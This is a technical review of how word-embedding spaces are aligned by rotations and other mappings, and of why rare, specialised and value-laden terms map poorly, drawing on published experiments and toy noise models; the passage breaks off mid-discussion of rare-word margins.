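# Where translation between embedding spaces fails: rare words, abstract concepts and mismatched training corpora

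## How one embedding space is mapped onto another and how the result is scored

An embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a model assigns to a word or a text. The list is a vector that gives the item's position as a point in space. Items that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the distance between two words' points roughly measures how differently people use those words. A model's embedding space consists of all the vectors it produces and the distances between them.

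Two models trained separately have embedding spaces with unrelated coordinates. A mapping is a function that takes vectors from one space to the other so that each word lands near its counterpart. Researchers first built mappings to translate between languages, and later used them to compare historical periods and political communities. Mappings work well for common words in models trained on similar text and less well elsewhere. It is still unclear how badly they do on specialised and value-laden terms such as "fairness" or "reasonable care", which matters because agreements between people often depend on those terms.

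### Where the coordinates come from

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, describe one standard recipe, the skip-gram model. The program runs through a large body of text (a corpus) and at each word predicts the words a few places to the left and right. Every word $w$ has two vectors, $v_w$ for when it stands in the middle and $u_w$ for when it is one of the neighbours. The predicted chance that a word $c$ turns up near $w$ grows with the dot product of the two:

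$$p(c \mid w) \propto \exp(u_c^\top v_w)$$

Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the text. "School" and "university" appear in similar contexts, so the adjustments move their vectors closer together. The vectors are learned from which words occur together, not from definitions. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) expresses this co-occurrence as the ratio $P(i,j)/P(i)P(j)$, which compares how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together with how often they would if they were scattered through the text independently.

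If the same model is trained twice on the same corpus, the vector for "cat" will point in different directions after the two runs, because each run starts from random numbers (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*). Training never corrects this, because the formula above contains only dot products, and these don't change when every vector is turned by the same rotation $Q$: $(Qu)^\top(Qv) = u^\top Q^\top Q v = u^\top v$. Every prediction stays the same, so training on the text can't favor one orientation over another. As Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) explain in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, such a rotation preserves all similarities within a space but makes it meaningless to compare a word's vector in one space directly with its vector in the other.

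### The assumption of a shared shape

Rotating one embedding space onto another assumes that the two are nearly isomorphic, meaning that they have nearly the same internal pattern of distances or neighbours. Mikolov and colleagues plotted the English and Spanish words for the numbers one to five and for several animals, rotated the plots by hand, and got similar arrangements. They attributed the similarity to languages sharing concepts grounded in the same world, such as that a cat is smaller than a dog.

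The assumption that two embedding spaces have the same shape is very nearly true for two runs on one corpus. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) could perfectly align two English spaces that differed only in their random starting numbers. The assumption holds less well between languages. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) linked nearest neighbours among the ten most frequent English nouns into a graph, did the same for the German translations, and found that the two graphs did not match. They repeated the check on ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, and the graphs matched for one sample.

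A single changed neighbour is enough to fail that test, yet mappings from English to Spanish still work fairly well, so a graded measure is more informative. *Cross-Lingual BERT Contextual Embedding Space Mapping with Isotropic and Isometric Conditions* (2021) describes one that takes a set of translation pairs and correlates the similarities among the words in one language with the similarities among their translations. The higher the correlation, the more easily a rotation can align one space with the other.

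### Fitting the rotation

To fit a mapping one needs anchor pairs, items known or assumed to correspond in the two spaces. Mikolov and colleagues took the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language, got their translations from Google Translate, and looked for the matrix $W$ that brought each source vector closest to the vector of its translation. A mapping fitted from given pairs like these is a supervised mapping. Later work, which Conneau and colleagues follow, got better translations by allowing only orthogonal matrices, that is, rotations and mirror images. The task then becomes the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

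$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert WX - Y \rVert_F$$

The columns of $X$ are the source vectors of the anchor pairs, the columns of $Y$ are their partners in the target space, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared differences. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so minimising the mismatch is the same as maximising the sum of the dot products between mapped vectors and their partners. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (again allowing mirror images). Applied to $YX^\top$, it gives $YX^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$. The exact solution is $W^* = UV^\top$, which omits the stretch $\Sigma$.

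A made-up example in two dimensions shows what the formula can and cannot do. Let all vectors have length one, so that only their angles matter. In the first space "cat" lies at 0° and "dog" at 40°. In the second they lie at 80° and 140°. Aligning "cat" takes a rotation of 80° and aligning "dog" takes 100°, so the best compromise is 90°, which leaves both words 10° off. No rotation can remove this error, because rotating preserves the angle between the two words, which is 40° in one space and 60° in the other. The same 90° rotation moves "treaty", which was not an anchor, from 200° to 290°. If the second space has "treaty" at 300° and "contract" at 285°, the mapping is again off by 10°, but this time the nearest neighbour is the wrong word, "contract".

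The benefit of this rigidity is that the source space keeps its own neighbourhoods after the move. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the mapping requires two spaces with the same number of dimensions, a linear relation between them, and correspondences that are either given or worked out from the data.

### Doing without a dictionary

Conneau and colleagues worked out the correspondences from the shape of the two spaces alone, which makes their mapping unsupervised. The method starts with a rough guess from adversarial training. A small neural network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish mapped source vectors from genuine target vectors, while training adjusts $W$ to make the discriminator misclassify them. Once the discriminator can no longer separate the two clouds of points, they roughly overlap. If the clouds have the same distinctive shape, the hope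 is that they overlap in the correct orientation.

To turn this rough overlap into a dictionary, Conneau and colleagues take the most frequent words and keep only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each word is the other's closest match. They then refine the mapping by solving the Procrustes problem with those pairs as anchors. Repeating the cycle with the improved mapping usually added less than one percentage point.

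From English to Spanish, the adversarial step alone ranked the correct translation first for 75.7% of test words, and refinement raised this to 81.7%. A supervised mapping learned from 5,000 given pairs reached 81.4%. From English to Russian, the three figures were 37.2%, 44.0% and 51.7%, so refinement does not always make up for the missing dictionary. Søgaard and colleagues later found that the method can collapse when the two corpora or training algorithms differ. A more recent method, vec2vec, extends mapping without pairs to text encoders, which are networks that turn a whole sentence or passage into one embedding.

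Frequent words determine the rotation, which is then applied to the rest of the vocabulary. Conneau and colleagues give two reasons for relying on them. Training updates a rare word's vector only a few times, so its position is less reliable. A rare word is also more likely to occur in different contexts in the two corpora, in which case even well-trained vectors will not correspond. They showed the discriminator only the 50,000 most frequent words, because including rarer ones had made the results slightly but noticeably worse. Rare words can also harm supervised mappings. In *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014) raised the number of English–Italian training pairs from 5,000 to 20,000 by adding progressively less frequent words, and accuracy with plain nearest-neighbour search fell from 30.3% to 25.1%. They attributed the drop,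 probably rightly, to noise from the less frequent words.

### Hubs

After mapping a word's vector, one looks up the nearest target vector. In high-dimensional spaces, some vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbour of many unrelated vectors, which causes wrong matches. Dinu and colleagues counted how often each Italian word appeared among the twenty nearest neighbours of 1,500 test words. No word appeared in more than 11 of the lists when the queries were the true Italian vectors. With vectors mapped from English, the maximum rose to 57 for one version of the mapping and 40 for another. The worst hubs were mostly low-frequency junk strings such as "blockmonthoff". The date string "11/09/2002" was returned as the Italian for "backwardness" and was among the twenty nearest neighbours of 110 English words.

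Conneau and colleagues correct for this with cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS, which penalises a candidate for being close to everything:

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(a, b) = 2\cos(a, b) - r_S(b) - r_T(a)$$

Here $a$ is the mapped vector of the source word, $b$ is the vector of a candidate in the target space, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The term $r_S(b)$ is the average similarity of the candidate to its $K$ nearest mapped source words, and $r_T(a)$ is the average similarity of the mapped source word to its $K$ nearest target words. They set $K$ to 10 and found that the exact value made little difference.

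Suppose a hub has cosine 0.70 with the query and the right translation has 0.66, while their averages $r_S$ are 0.65 and 0.45. We can leave out $r_T$ because it is the same for both candidates. The hub then scores 1.40 − 0.65 = 0.75 and the right translation scores 1.32 − 0.45 = 0.87, so the right translation now ranks higher. On real data, the correction improved supervised mappings by as much as 7.2 percentage points, in the English–Esperanto case.

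### What precision at 1 depends on

The usual test is bilingual lexicon induction, which takes a word's nearest neighbour after mapping as its translation. It is usually scored by precision at 1 (P@1), the share of queries whose nearest neighbour is a correct match. The percentages above for Conneau and colleagues are P@1 scores from 1,500 queries, each with 200,000 candidates. Picking at random would succeed about once in 200,000 tries, so even a score of 20% is evidence of a good deal of shared structure.

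P@1 scores from different tests cannot be compared directly, though, because they depend heavily on how many candidates there are and how close together they lie. In the two-dimensional example, "treaty" would have counted as a success if "contract" had been missing from the vocabulary. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured a related effect between an image model and a language model. Using captioned pictures, they checked how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both spaces. The overlap was 13.5% with 1,024 items to choose from and 0.8% with 15 million. In the small collection, the two models often agreed because nothing closer was available. Unlike P@1, this score involves no mapping, but a small set of candidates can inflate P@1 in the same way. They also found that agreement between two image models or two text models held steady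 as the collection grew. A larger set of candidates therefore does not necessarily lower agreement, but it does reveal differences in fine structure that a small set hides.

P@1 also depends on the answer key. Mikolov and colleagues warned early on that their key counted synonyms as mistakes. In *Lost in Evaluation*, Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019) found that a quarter of the entries in the widely used test dictionaries released by Conneau and colleagues were proper nouns, and many valid translations were missing. When they checked the answers by hand for English to Bulgarian, one system's apparent lead over another shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 0.1.

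Errors in the answer key can also inflate a mapping's score. *A Survey of Neural-Network-Based Methods Utilising Comparable Data for Finding Translation Equivalents* (Denisová and Rychlý, 2024) reproduces English–Korean results in which one system, using embeddings trained on Wikipedia, scored 49% on an automatically generated dictionary and 29% on data compiled by lexicographers. With embeddings from a general web corpus, the same system scored about 35% and 36%, respectively. A gap of a few points between two published P@1 scores is therefore weak evidence that one mapping is better, unless both were scored with the same candidates and answer key.

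### Finding the counterpart and sharing the meaning

P@1 was designed for translation, where the task is to find a term's counterpart. Between two models of English this is usually trivial, since the counterpart of "fairness" is "fairness". But the shared spelling doesn't show whether the two models use the word alike.

In *We Don't Speak the Same Language*, KhudaBukhsh, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) treated the comments under CNN's and Fox News's YouTube videos as two languages and translated from one to the other. Most words should translate to themselves, as "grape" to "grape". But "democrats" in CNN-English translated to "republicans" in Fox-English, and "solar" to "fossil". Both groups of commenters know which party "democrats" refers to, but they use the word in different contexts. Hamilton and colleagues made the same kind of comparison across time, looking at words that kept their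 spelling while their use changed. "Broadcast" once appeared with words about scattering seed, and "awful" with words about majesty.

Spelling is a poorer guide across languages, where a word that looks the same may not even be the counterpart. *A Computational Approach to Measuring the Semantic Divergence of Cognates* (2020) uses a list of 710 Spanish–Portuguese word pairs, of which 372 are false friends, words that look alike but mean different things. The list was compiled to test for false friends, so this proportion doesn't represent the two languages as a whole. Researchers still use shared spelling as an easy source of anchor pairs. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of Sinhala over several centuries, anchors its mappings on 210 words whose written form stayed the same. That is reasonable if most of these words were also still used in the same way, which their spelling can't guarantee.

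A P@1 result is only a loose guide to whether two corpora use a word the same way. A hit means that no other candidate was nearer, but in a sparse region the nearest candidate may still be far away. A miss may mean very little, because the word may have been translated as a near-synonym, as when KhudaBukhsh and colleagues found "allegations" translated as "accusations" and "lmao" as "lol". For two models that share a vocabulary, the distance between a term's two vectors after mapping is more relevant.

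Distance is also hard to interpret for rare words. In *Dialectograms*, Enggaard, Lohse and colleagues (2023) mapped embeddings of a Democratic and a Republican forum on Reddit onto each other. They found that the rarer a word was, the further apart its two vectors tended to lie (a rank correlation of −0.51), even after they dropped every word with fewer than 100 occurrences in either forum. Hamilton and colleagues had found a similar pattern in historical text and interpreted it as a law of language that frequent words change more slowly. Enggaard and colleagues doubt that real disagreement between two communities would follow word frequency this way. They suspect the embedding method causes the correlation and cite a controlled experiment as support, but their own attempts to remove it failed. A large distance for a rare political term may reflect a real difference in use, or only that the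 word occurred too few times for either model to place it reliably.

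## What the mathematics of a single shared mapping predicts

In the example of "cat" and "dog", no rotation could remove the error, because rotating preserves the angle between two words. It preserves every distance too. For any two source vectors $a$ and $b$ and any orthogonal matrix $W$,

$$\lVert Wa - Wb \rVert^2 = (a-b)^\top W^\top W (a-b) = \lVert a-b \rVert^2$$

because $W^\top W = I$. If two models disagree about how close two terms are, different rotations only divide the error differently between the two.

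### How large the error must be

Suppose "fairness" and "equality" have a cosine of 0.7 in one model and 0.3 in another. They lie 45.6° apart in the first and 72.5° apart in the second. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the angles by which a rotation misses their two counterparts. Going from one counterpart to the other by way of the two mapped vectors can't be shorter than going directly, so

$$72.5^\circ \le e_1 + 45.6^\circ + e_2$$

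The errors add up to at least about 27°, so at least one term lands 13.5° or more from its counterpart. This holds in 300 dimensions as well as in two, and adding anchor pairs doesn't help.

The worse-placed term has the smallest possible error when both terms are off by the same amount. Most anchors are frequent words. If "equality" is an anchor and lands exactly on its counterpart, "fairness" will be off by at least 27°.

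Whether that error causes a wrong match depends on how close the counterpart's neighbours are. A wrong word can be nearer than the counterpart only if it lies within twice the error of the counterpart. An error of 13.5° can therefore cause a wrong match only if the counterpart has a very close neighbour, with a cosine above 0.89. At 27° the threshold drops to 0.59, and many words that are only related may pass it. Nakashole and Flauger (2018), in *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, collected about 4,000 English words with a cosine of at least 0.5 to "antibiotic". The same disagreement between two models may therefore sharply lower P@1 in a crowded region without affecting it in a sparse one.

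### Rare words in a toy model

So far each word has had an exact position in each space, but in practice a model estimates that position from a limited number of occurrences. In *A Discriminative Latent-Variable Model for Bilingual Lexicon Induction*, Ruder, Cotterell and colleagues (2018) give a probability model that leads to the Procrustes solution. Each target vector is the rotated source vector plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and the most probable rotation is the one with the smallest squared mismatch. Their noise is equally large for every word. The toy model below makes it depend on how often the word occurs, using illustrative numbers, not measurements.

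Let each occurrence of a word give one noisy reading of where the word belongs, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A vector that averages $n$ readings has an error of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Let the rotation be perfect and the word occur $n$ times in each corpus. The errors in the two spaces are independent, so along any one direction the gap between the mapped vector and its counterpart has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. Now put one competitor at a distance $m$ from the counterpart, which is the margin. The competitor wins when noise carries the mapped vector more than half the margin towards it, and the chance of that is

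$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m/2}{\sqrt{2/n}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m\sqrt{n}}{2\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With a margin of 0.4:

| Occurrences in each corpus | Chance of losing to one competitor | Chance of losing to at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | near 0 | near 0 |
| 100 | 8% | 56% |
| 25 | 24% | 94% |
| 4 | 39% | 99% |

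The last column assumes that the ten competitors lie in perpendicular directions from the counterpart, which makes their chances of being chosen instead of it independent. If all ten lay in the same direction, they would cause no more errors than the nearest one alone. Real neighbours presumably fall between these two cases.

The risk from a single competitor depends only on the product $m\sqrt{n}$, so a word with half the margin needs four times as many occurrences to keep the same risk. Keeping that risk below 1% takes about 270 occurrences at a margin of 0.4 and about 4,300 at a margin of 0.1. A specialised term surrounded by near-synonyms is therefore at greater risk than its frequency alone suggests, but experiments are needed to show whether rare words have narrower margins.

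A large corpus on one side hardly helps if the term is rare in the other. A term that occurs 10,000 times in one corpus and four times in the other still has a 34% chance of losing to one competitor, because nearly all the noise comes from the smaller count.

More anchor pairs can make the rotation accurate, because noise largely averages out across thousands of pairs, but they don't reduce the noise in a rare word's own vector. That noise also makes rare words poor anchors. If noise shrinks with frequency, the most probable rotation weights each pair by its reliability, whereas the ordinary Procrustes solution weights all pairs equally. Leaving rare words out of the fit, as Conneau and colleagues did, is a crude form of this weighting.

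### Whether one mapping suits every region

The toy model assumed a perfect rotation. A rotation estimated from data fits the regions where most anchors lie. It will also fit the other regions if a single rotation relates the two spaces. Otherwise, a mapping fitted on everyday vocabulary may be wrong for legal vocabulary, even for terms that occur often.

Peng, Stevenson and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, give a condition for one linear mapping to be enough. It concerns analogies, such as "king" is to "man" as "queen" is to "woman", which appear in embeddings as nearly equal differences:

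$$v_{king} - v_{man} \approx v_{queen} - v_{woman}$$

They prove that the true mapping is affine (linear, plus a shift) if and only if it preserves all such equalities. An affine mapping preserves them because its matrix turns equal differences into equal differences and the shift cancels. To prove the converse, they first centre the spaces so that zero maps to zero. Because $(x+y)-y = x-0$, a mapping $M$ that preserves equal differences must satisfy $M(x+y) = M(x)+M(y)$. From this they show that $M$ preserves multiplication by whole numbers, then by fractions, and finally by all real numbers.

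The last step requires $M$ to be continuous. The argument also assumes that the space contains every sum of its vectors, but a vocabulary is a set of separate points. The theorem is therefore only a rough guide to real embeddings. A map that preserves analogies also isn't necessarily a rotation, because stretching a space along one axis keeps every analogy but changes most distances.

One of their examples of a broken analogy comes from finance. In China and Japan, red traditionally marks a rise and green a fall, while in the United States and Britain it is the other way round. A linear mapping that correctly matched "rise" and "fall" would tend to put the Chinese "red" near the English "green", even though neither colour word is rare or abstract. A political term could be mistranslated in the same way if two communities associate it with opposite things.

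Peng and colleagues also tested the link between analogies and linear fit on twelve languages and three sets of embeddings. The rank correlation was positive in all 18 groups of results, ranging from 0.58 to 0.96. But their analogy score combines accuracies measured separately in each language, so poor vectors could lower both the score and the linear fit and produce some of the correlation. The analogies covered capitals, nationalities, male and female terms, animals and plurals, so the results provide little evidence about moral or legal vocabulary.

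To look for regional differences directly, Nakashole and Flauger fitted separate linear mappings from English into German for different neighbourhoods, each made up of all the English words within a cosine of 0.5 of a chosen word. They measured precision at 10, the percentage of words with a correct translation among the ten nearest neighbours. The mapping fitted around "multivitamins" scored 68.2% on its own neighbourhood, 67.3% on the one around "antibiotic" and 14.7% on the one around "dinosaur".

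That collapse is weaker evidence against a single linear mapping than it looks. Words near "multivitamins" point in broadly similar directions, so a mapping fitted on them is poorly determined elsewhere and could fail around "dinosaur" even if one linear mapping were correct everywhere. A better comparison is with a global mapping fitted on all the neighbourhoods together. Around "dinosaur", the global mapping scored 63.2% and the local one 77.1%, and the local mapping scored higher in all seven German neighbourhoods. The results for Portuguese and Swedish were more mixed. Around "genus", for example, the global mapping into Swedish scored 56.4% and the local one 56.0%.

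In all three languages, the local mapping improved accuracy most around names, for example from 38.5% to 67.4% around "Copenhagen" in German and from 24.3% to 57.1% around "Kristoffersen" in Swedish. None of the 21 neighbourhoods was centred on a moral, political or legal word, so we have to infer how the local mapping would perform around those words.

Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, used the Gromov–Hausdorff distance to measure the misfit between whole spaces. This is roughly the distance from the worst-placed point to its nearest neighbour in the other space, after rigid motion has aligned the two spaces as closely as possible. The exact calculation is intractable, so they estimated a lower bound from the 5,000 most frequent words in each language. It was 0.17 for English–French, 0.44 for English–Russian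 and 0.92 for English–Korean, which suggests that a rotation doesn't always fit even frequent words well. Larger distances went with lower translation accuracy, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.87 in absolute value for four methods.

Some of this misfit comes from training the models separately rather than from differences between the languages. In *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019) trained a model for each language and mapped one onto the other, and compared this with training both languages jointly in one space on the same translated texts. From Finnish to English, P@1 was 26.3% with mapping and 65.2% with joint training. From Spanish to English, it was 65.4% with mapping and 68.7% with joint training.

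The comparison isn't quite even, because joint training used word-by-word alignments between the texts, while the mapping was unsupervised. The Finnish corpus was also far smaller than the Spanish one. Still, the Finnish result shows that a difficult language pair can share a space when the models are trained together, though this doesn't help two parties who already have separate models.

### Mappings that vary from place to place

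The mildest alternative to a single rotation is to allow any matrix, which can stretch the space as well as rotate it and so isn't subject to the 13.5° bound. This extra freedom evidently doesn't fix much. Glavaš and Vulić (2020), in *Non-Linear Instance-Based Cross-Lingual Mapping for Non-Isomorphic Embedding Spaces*, compared two such methods with VecMap, a strong method based on rotations, on 28 language pairs. The two methods averaged 35.3% and 33.8%, and VecMap averaged 36.1%.

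Their own method, InstaMap, starts with one rotation and then corrects each word locally. Let $x$ be a word's vector after the rotation, and let $x_1,\dots,x_K$ be its nearest neighbours among the rotated anchors, with partners $y_1,\dots,y_K$ in the target space. The corrected vector is

$$x' = x + \frac{\sum_k \cos(x,x_k)\,(y_k - x_k)}{\sum_k \cos(x,x_k)}$$

The word moves by the average of the rotation's errors on nearby anchors. In the previous section's made-up example, "treaty" landed 10° short of its counterpart and matched "contract" instead. If "pact" and "accord" are anchors that also landed about 10° short, the correction moves "treaty" into place. If only "treaty" differs between the two models, its neighbours provide no correction and the error remains.

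Applying this method after VecMap raised average P@1 from 36.1% to 38.7%, and from 24.2% to 27.7% on the six hardest pairs. The method used 5,000 anchor pairs and generally worked best when it averaged over 50 to 90 of them for each word. With very few neighbours, it made VecMap's results worse. For a specialised term, the nearest 70 anchors may include many that aren't really related to it, so the correction would come from the wrong region. A larger general dictionary may not solve this, since going from 2,500 to 12,500 word pairs didn't increase the gain on the three language pairs that Glavaš and Vulić tested. They suspect that hubs among the added words cancelled the benefit.

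*LNMap* (Mohiuddin, Bari and Joty, 2020) replaces the rotation with neural networks. A small non-linear network re-encodes each space, and another maps one re-encoded space onto the other. In 20 translation tasks between English and less-resourced languages, such as Tamil and Estonian, LNMap averaged 43.4% with 1,000 given pairs, while the best competing method averaged 38.2% with the same pairs. With 5,000 pairs, the averages were 46.9% and 45.8%. VecMap's unsupervised version reached 41.5% with no given pairs, so the gain from a non-linear mapping is probably closer to two points than to five. For well-resourced languages, LNMap scored 67.7% with 5,000 pairs, compared with 69.9% for a variant with linear re-encoding.

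LNMap starts with few anchor pairs and generates more as it trains. After each round, it adds the most similar matches from the 15,000 most frequent words in each language, 2,000 more each time. These extra pairs come from common vocabulary, so they help least with specialised terms.

Fitting a separate mapping for each region has a similar drawback. *NORMA* (Nakashole, 2018) objects that it requires finding suitable regions and then gathering enough anchor pairs in each. NORMA instead learns 2,000 neighbourhoods together with a single mapping. Its best version beat earlier methods from English to Russian (50.3% against 48.3%) and to Chinese (43.3% against 41.0%), but trailed them by two to three points on closely related languages. These gains are poor evidence for mappings that vary by region, because the published equations for that version are a chain of linear steps, which is equivalent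 to one linear mapping. The improvement must come from how the method fits the matrix. Two-layer neural networks, which can learn a nonlinear mapping, scored 0% in the same experiments.

Even a plain linear mapping needs many word pairs. Fifty pairs can fix a rotation in at most 50 of 300 dimensions, leaving the rest undetermined. Patra and colleagues found that one supervised linear method scored 0.1% from English to Spanish with 50 pairs, 22.9% with 500 and 80.9% with 5,000. Their own method reached 82.1% with 50 pairs by also using the overall shape of the two spaces, which works when the shapes are similar. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020) points out that unsupervised methods depend on this similarity even more than mapping in general does, so they should be the first to fail when it is missing.

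### What each kind of failure should look like

Several assumptions of the toy model fail in practice. For example, it treats occurrences of a word as independent measurements, but a technical term may appear fifty times in one document and nowhere else, which gives far less information than fifty uses spread across different documents.

The toy model also assumes that a word's vector depends only on that word's own occurrences. But fastText, which supplied the vectors for many of these experiments, builds a word's vector partly from letter sequences it shares with other words. The rare legal term "arbitrability" would draw on "arbitration", which helps, and on "arbitrary", which doesn't. Its position varies less than its frequency suggests but may be consistently wrong. Two English fastText models could misplace the word in the same way and still match it perfectly. Rare words should therefore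 be matched more accurately than the toy model predicts, and the remaining wrong matches should often be spelled like the right word.

Ruder and colleagues assume that each word has at most one counterpart and that no two words share a counterpart. They note that this is probably false for languages with many word forms. Denisová and Rychlý point out, for example, that the English "fluid" corresponds in Estonian to *vedelik*, *vedeliku* and *vedelikku*. Only very small margins separate these forms as candidate translations. Between two English models, a word's counterpart is obvious, but a single vector still has to cover several senses. "Consideration" means careful thought in everyday English and something of value given in exchange for a promise in contract law. A general corpus and a legal corpus contain these senses in different proportions, so more text of the same kinds won't bring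 the two vectors together.

This last case adds a permanent difference $\delta$ to the noise. If a word occurs $n_1$ times in one corpus and $n_2$ times in the other, the expected squared gap along the direction of that difference is

$$\delta^2 + \frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}$$

A poor fit between the rotation and the region also adds to $\delta$. The causes should leave different traces:

| Cause | Words affected | With more text of the same kind | With more anchors in the region |
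|---|---|---|---|
| Too few occurrences | Rare words on any topic | The gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ | No change |
| Different use | Particular terms, including frequent ones | The gap levels off above zero | Little change unless neighbouring words differ in the same way |
| Rotation unsuited to the region | Neighbouring words, with errors in similar directions | The shared error remains | A local correction helps |
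| Too few anchors overall | Nearly all words | No change | Accuracy improves across the vocabulary if the new anchors cover the missing directions |

Crowding can turn any of these gaps into a wrong match. The wrong answer should then be close in meaning to the right one, and the right one should usually be among the top ten candidates. Patra and colleagues give examples from unsupervised mapping into Russian, where "aunt" was translated as the Russian word for "grandmother" and "comedian" as the word for "actor".

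A specialised term may well be rare, far from most anchors and used differently by different groups. One way to separate noise from a difference in use is to split the documents of one corpus randomly into two halves and train a model on each. Use is the same in both halves apart from chance, so the gap for a rare word mostly reflects noise. If the gap is much larger when the second model is trained on another community's text with similar word counts, the excess points to a difference in use or a rotation that doesn't suit the region. Training twice on the whole corpus wouldn't work as a baseline, because both models would see the same occurrences. For that reason, we can learn little about this kind of noise from the perfect alignment that Conneau and colleagues got from two such runs.

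These formulas do not depend on whether a word is abstract. An abstract word should map as well as a concrete one if it is equally frequent, has equally distant competitors, lies equally close to the anchors and is used as consistently in the two corpora. If abstract words still mapped worse under those conditions, the cause would have to be something this model leaves out.

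## Experiments on rare words

Most published scores for mappings are based on fairly common words. Braune, Hangya and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating bilingual word embeddings on the long tail*, built a test from English words that occurred only three to five times in the training text. They sampled the words from web pages, news commentary and medical documents, and a native German speaker translated each one. They left out words seen once or twice because these were very often tokenisation errors or foreign borrowings.

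The training data consisted of 4.4 million general and 3.1 million medical sentences in English and German. The anchor pairs were the most frequent words in each corpus (about 5,000 general and 6,000 medical) and their most likely translations, so only frequent words determined the mapping. For comparison, the experiments also tested 1,000 frequent words from each corpus.

They fitted the matrix in two ways. Ridge regression minimises the squared error, with a penalty on large entries. The max-margin method is meant to bring each mapped vector closer to its counterpart than to a sample of wrong words, by a set amount. The table gives P@1 in per cent for the better method in each case. The word2vec and fastText columns are for skip-gram vectors. The last column gives the share of test pairs that differ in at most 30% of their letters.

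| Test words | word2vec | fastText | All models combined | Combined, plus spelling | Spelling alone | Similarly spelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, web | 2.3 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 19.5 | 19.0 | 60.3 |
| Rare, news | 5.5 | 25.3 | 27.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 | 39.8 |
| Rare, medical | 0.1 | 12.5 | 15.1 | 26.3 | 26.0 | 76.7 |
| Frequent, general | 32.1 | 38.7 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 16.0 | 26.5 |
| Frequent, medical | 16.0 | 29.3 | 37.7 | 38.6 | 20.7 | 55.7 |

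With word2vec, the original program for training skip-gram vectors, the mapping almost completely failed on rare words. In the medical set, it correctly translated only one of the 1,109 test words (0.1%). The sampling-noise model in the previous section predicts failure on this scale for words seen about four times. The wrong answers also look like noise. For example, "snowstorms" was matched with the German for "skinhead", and "fire-extinguishers" with the German for "gold certificates".

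Frequent medical words scored half as high as frequent general ones, so rarity isn't the only difficulty. Part of the medical corpus consists of article titles and pairs of terms, which provide little context for learning a word.

### What the gain from spelling measures

FastText, which also learns vectors for letter sequences, raised P@1 on rare words to between 11.5% and 25.3%. The gain comes from related words within each language, not from similar spellings across languages, because the English and German models are trained separately. The German *Gewebespezifizität* ("tissue specificity") occurs only a handful of times, but its parts are more common and place its vector in roughly the right area. This provides information about the meaning of the parts, which can mislead, as when "cabin" was matched with the German for "airplane cabin" and "university" with "Harvard University".

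Braune and colleagues then combined the similarity scores of all their embedding models, with weights tuned on separate validation words. This corrected some near misses, such as "parenthood", which the best single model had translated as "fatherhood".

Their last step compared spelling across the languages. They counted the letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one word into the other, divided by length, and subtracted the result from one. "Glutenins" and the German *Glutenine* differ in one letter out of nine, so their similarity is 0.89. Adding this score to the combination raised P@1 on rare medical words from 15.1% to 26.3%. Spelling alone reached 26.0%, a difference of about three words, so the embeddings added almost nothing to it. In the news set, where fewer pairs are spelled alike, they added 11 points to the result from spelling alone.

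The spelling score does not depend on how either corpus uses a word. It matches so many medical terms because English and German share a technical vocabulary built from Latin and Greek, but it would also match the English "gift" with the German *Gift*, which means poison. Between two English models, it would match every word correctly. The more relevant medical figure for shared meaning is therefore 15.1%.

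### Rare words within one language

That experiment's comparison of rare and frequent words isn't fully controlled, because the frequent words had automatically generated translations and the German counterpart of a rare English word may itself be common or rare. Huang, Cai and Church (2020), in *Improving Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low Frequency Words*, removed most of these complications by mapping English onto English. They took two published sets of fastText vectors, one trained on Wikipedia and one on a web crawl, and tried to match each word in one set to the same word in the other. Each word then has exactly one correct match, and its frequency rank is broadly similar in both corpora.

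They sorted the 500,000 shared words by frequency into 50 bins of 10,000. In each bin they set aside 4,000 words for testing and drew anchor pairs from the other 6,000. Accuracy dropped markedly as words became rarer. Increasing the number of anchor pairs from 1,000 to 10,000 helped somewhat, but increasing it to 300,000 made hardly any further difference. A shortage of rare anchors can't explain the drop, because the anchors came equally from every bin and the largest set included 6,000 from each.

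Two measurements changed along with accuracy. The first is the margin, the similarity of the mapped vector $Wx$ to its true counterpart $y^*$ minus its similarity to the best competitor:

$$M(x) = \cos(Wx, y^*) - \max_{y \neq y^*} \cos(Wx, y)$$

A negative margin means a wrong match. The average margin shrank as words became rarer, which fits the sampling-noise model. But this doesn't independently test whether rare words have closer neighbours, because noise in a rare word's vector lowers its similarity to its counterpart. That shrinks the margin even if the true distances are the same for rare and common words.

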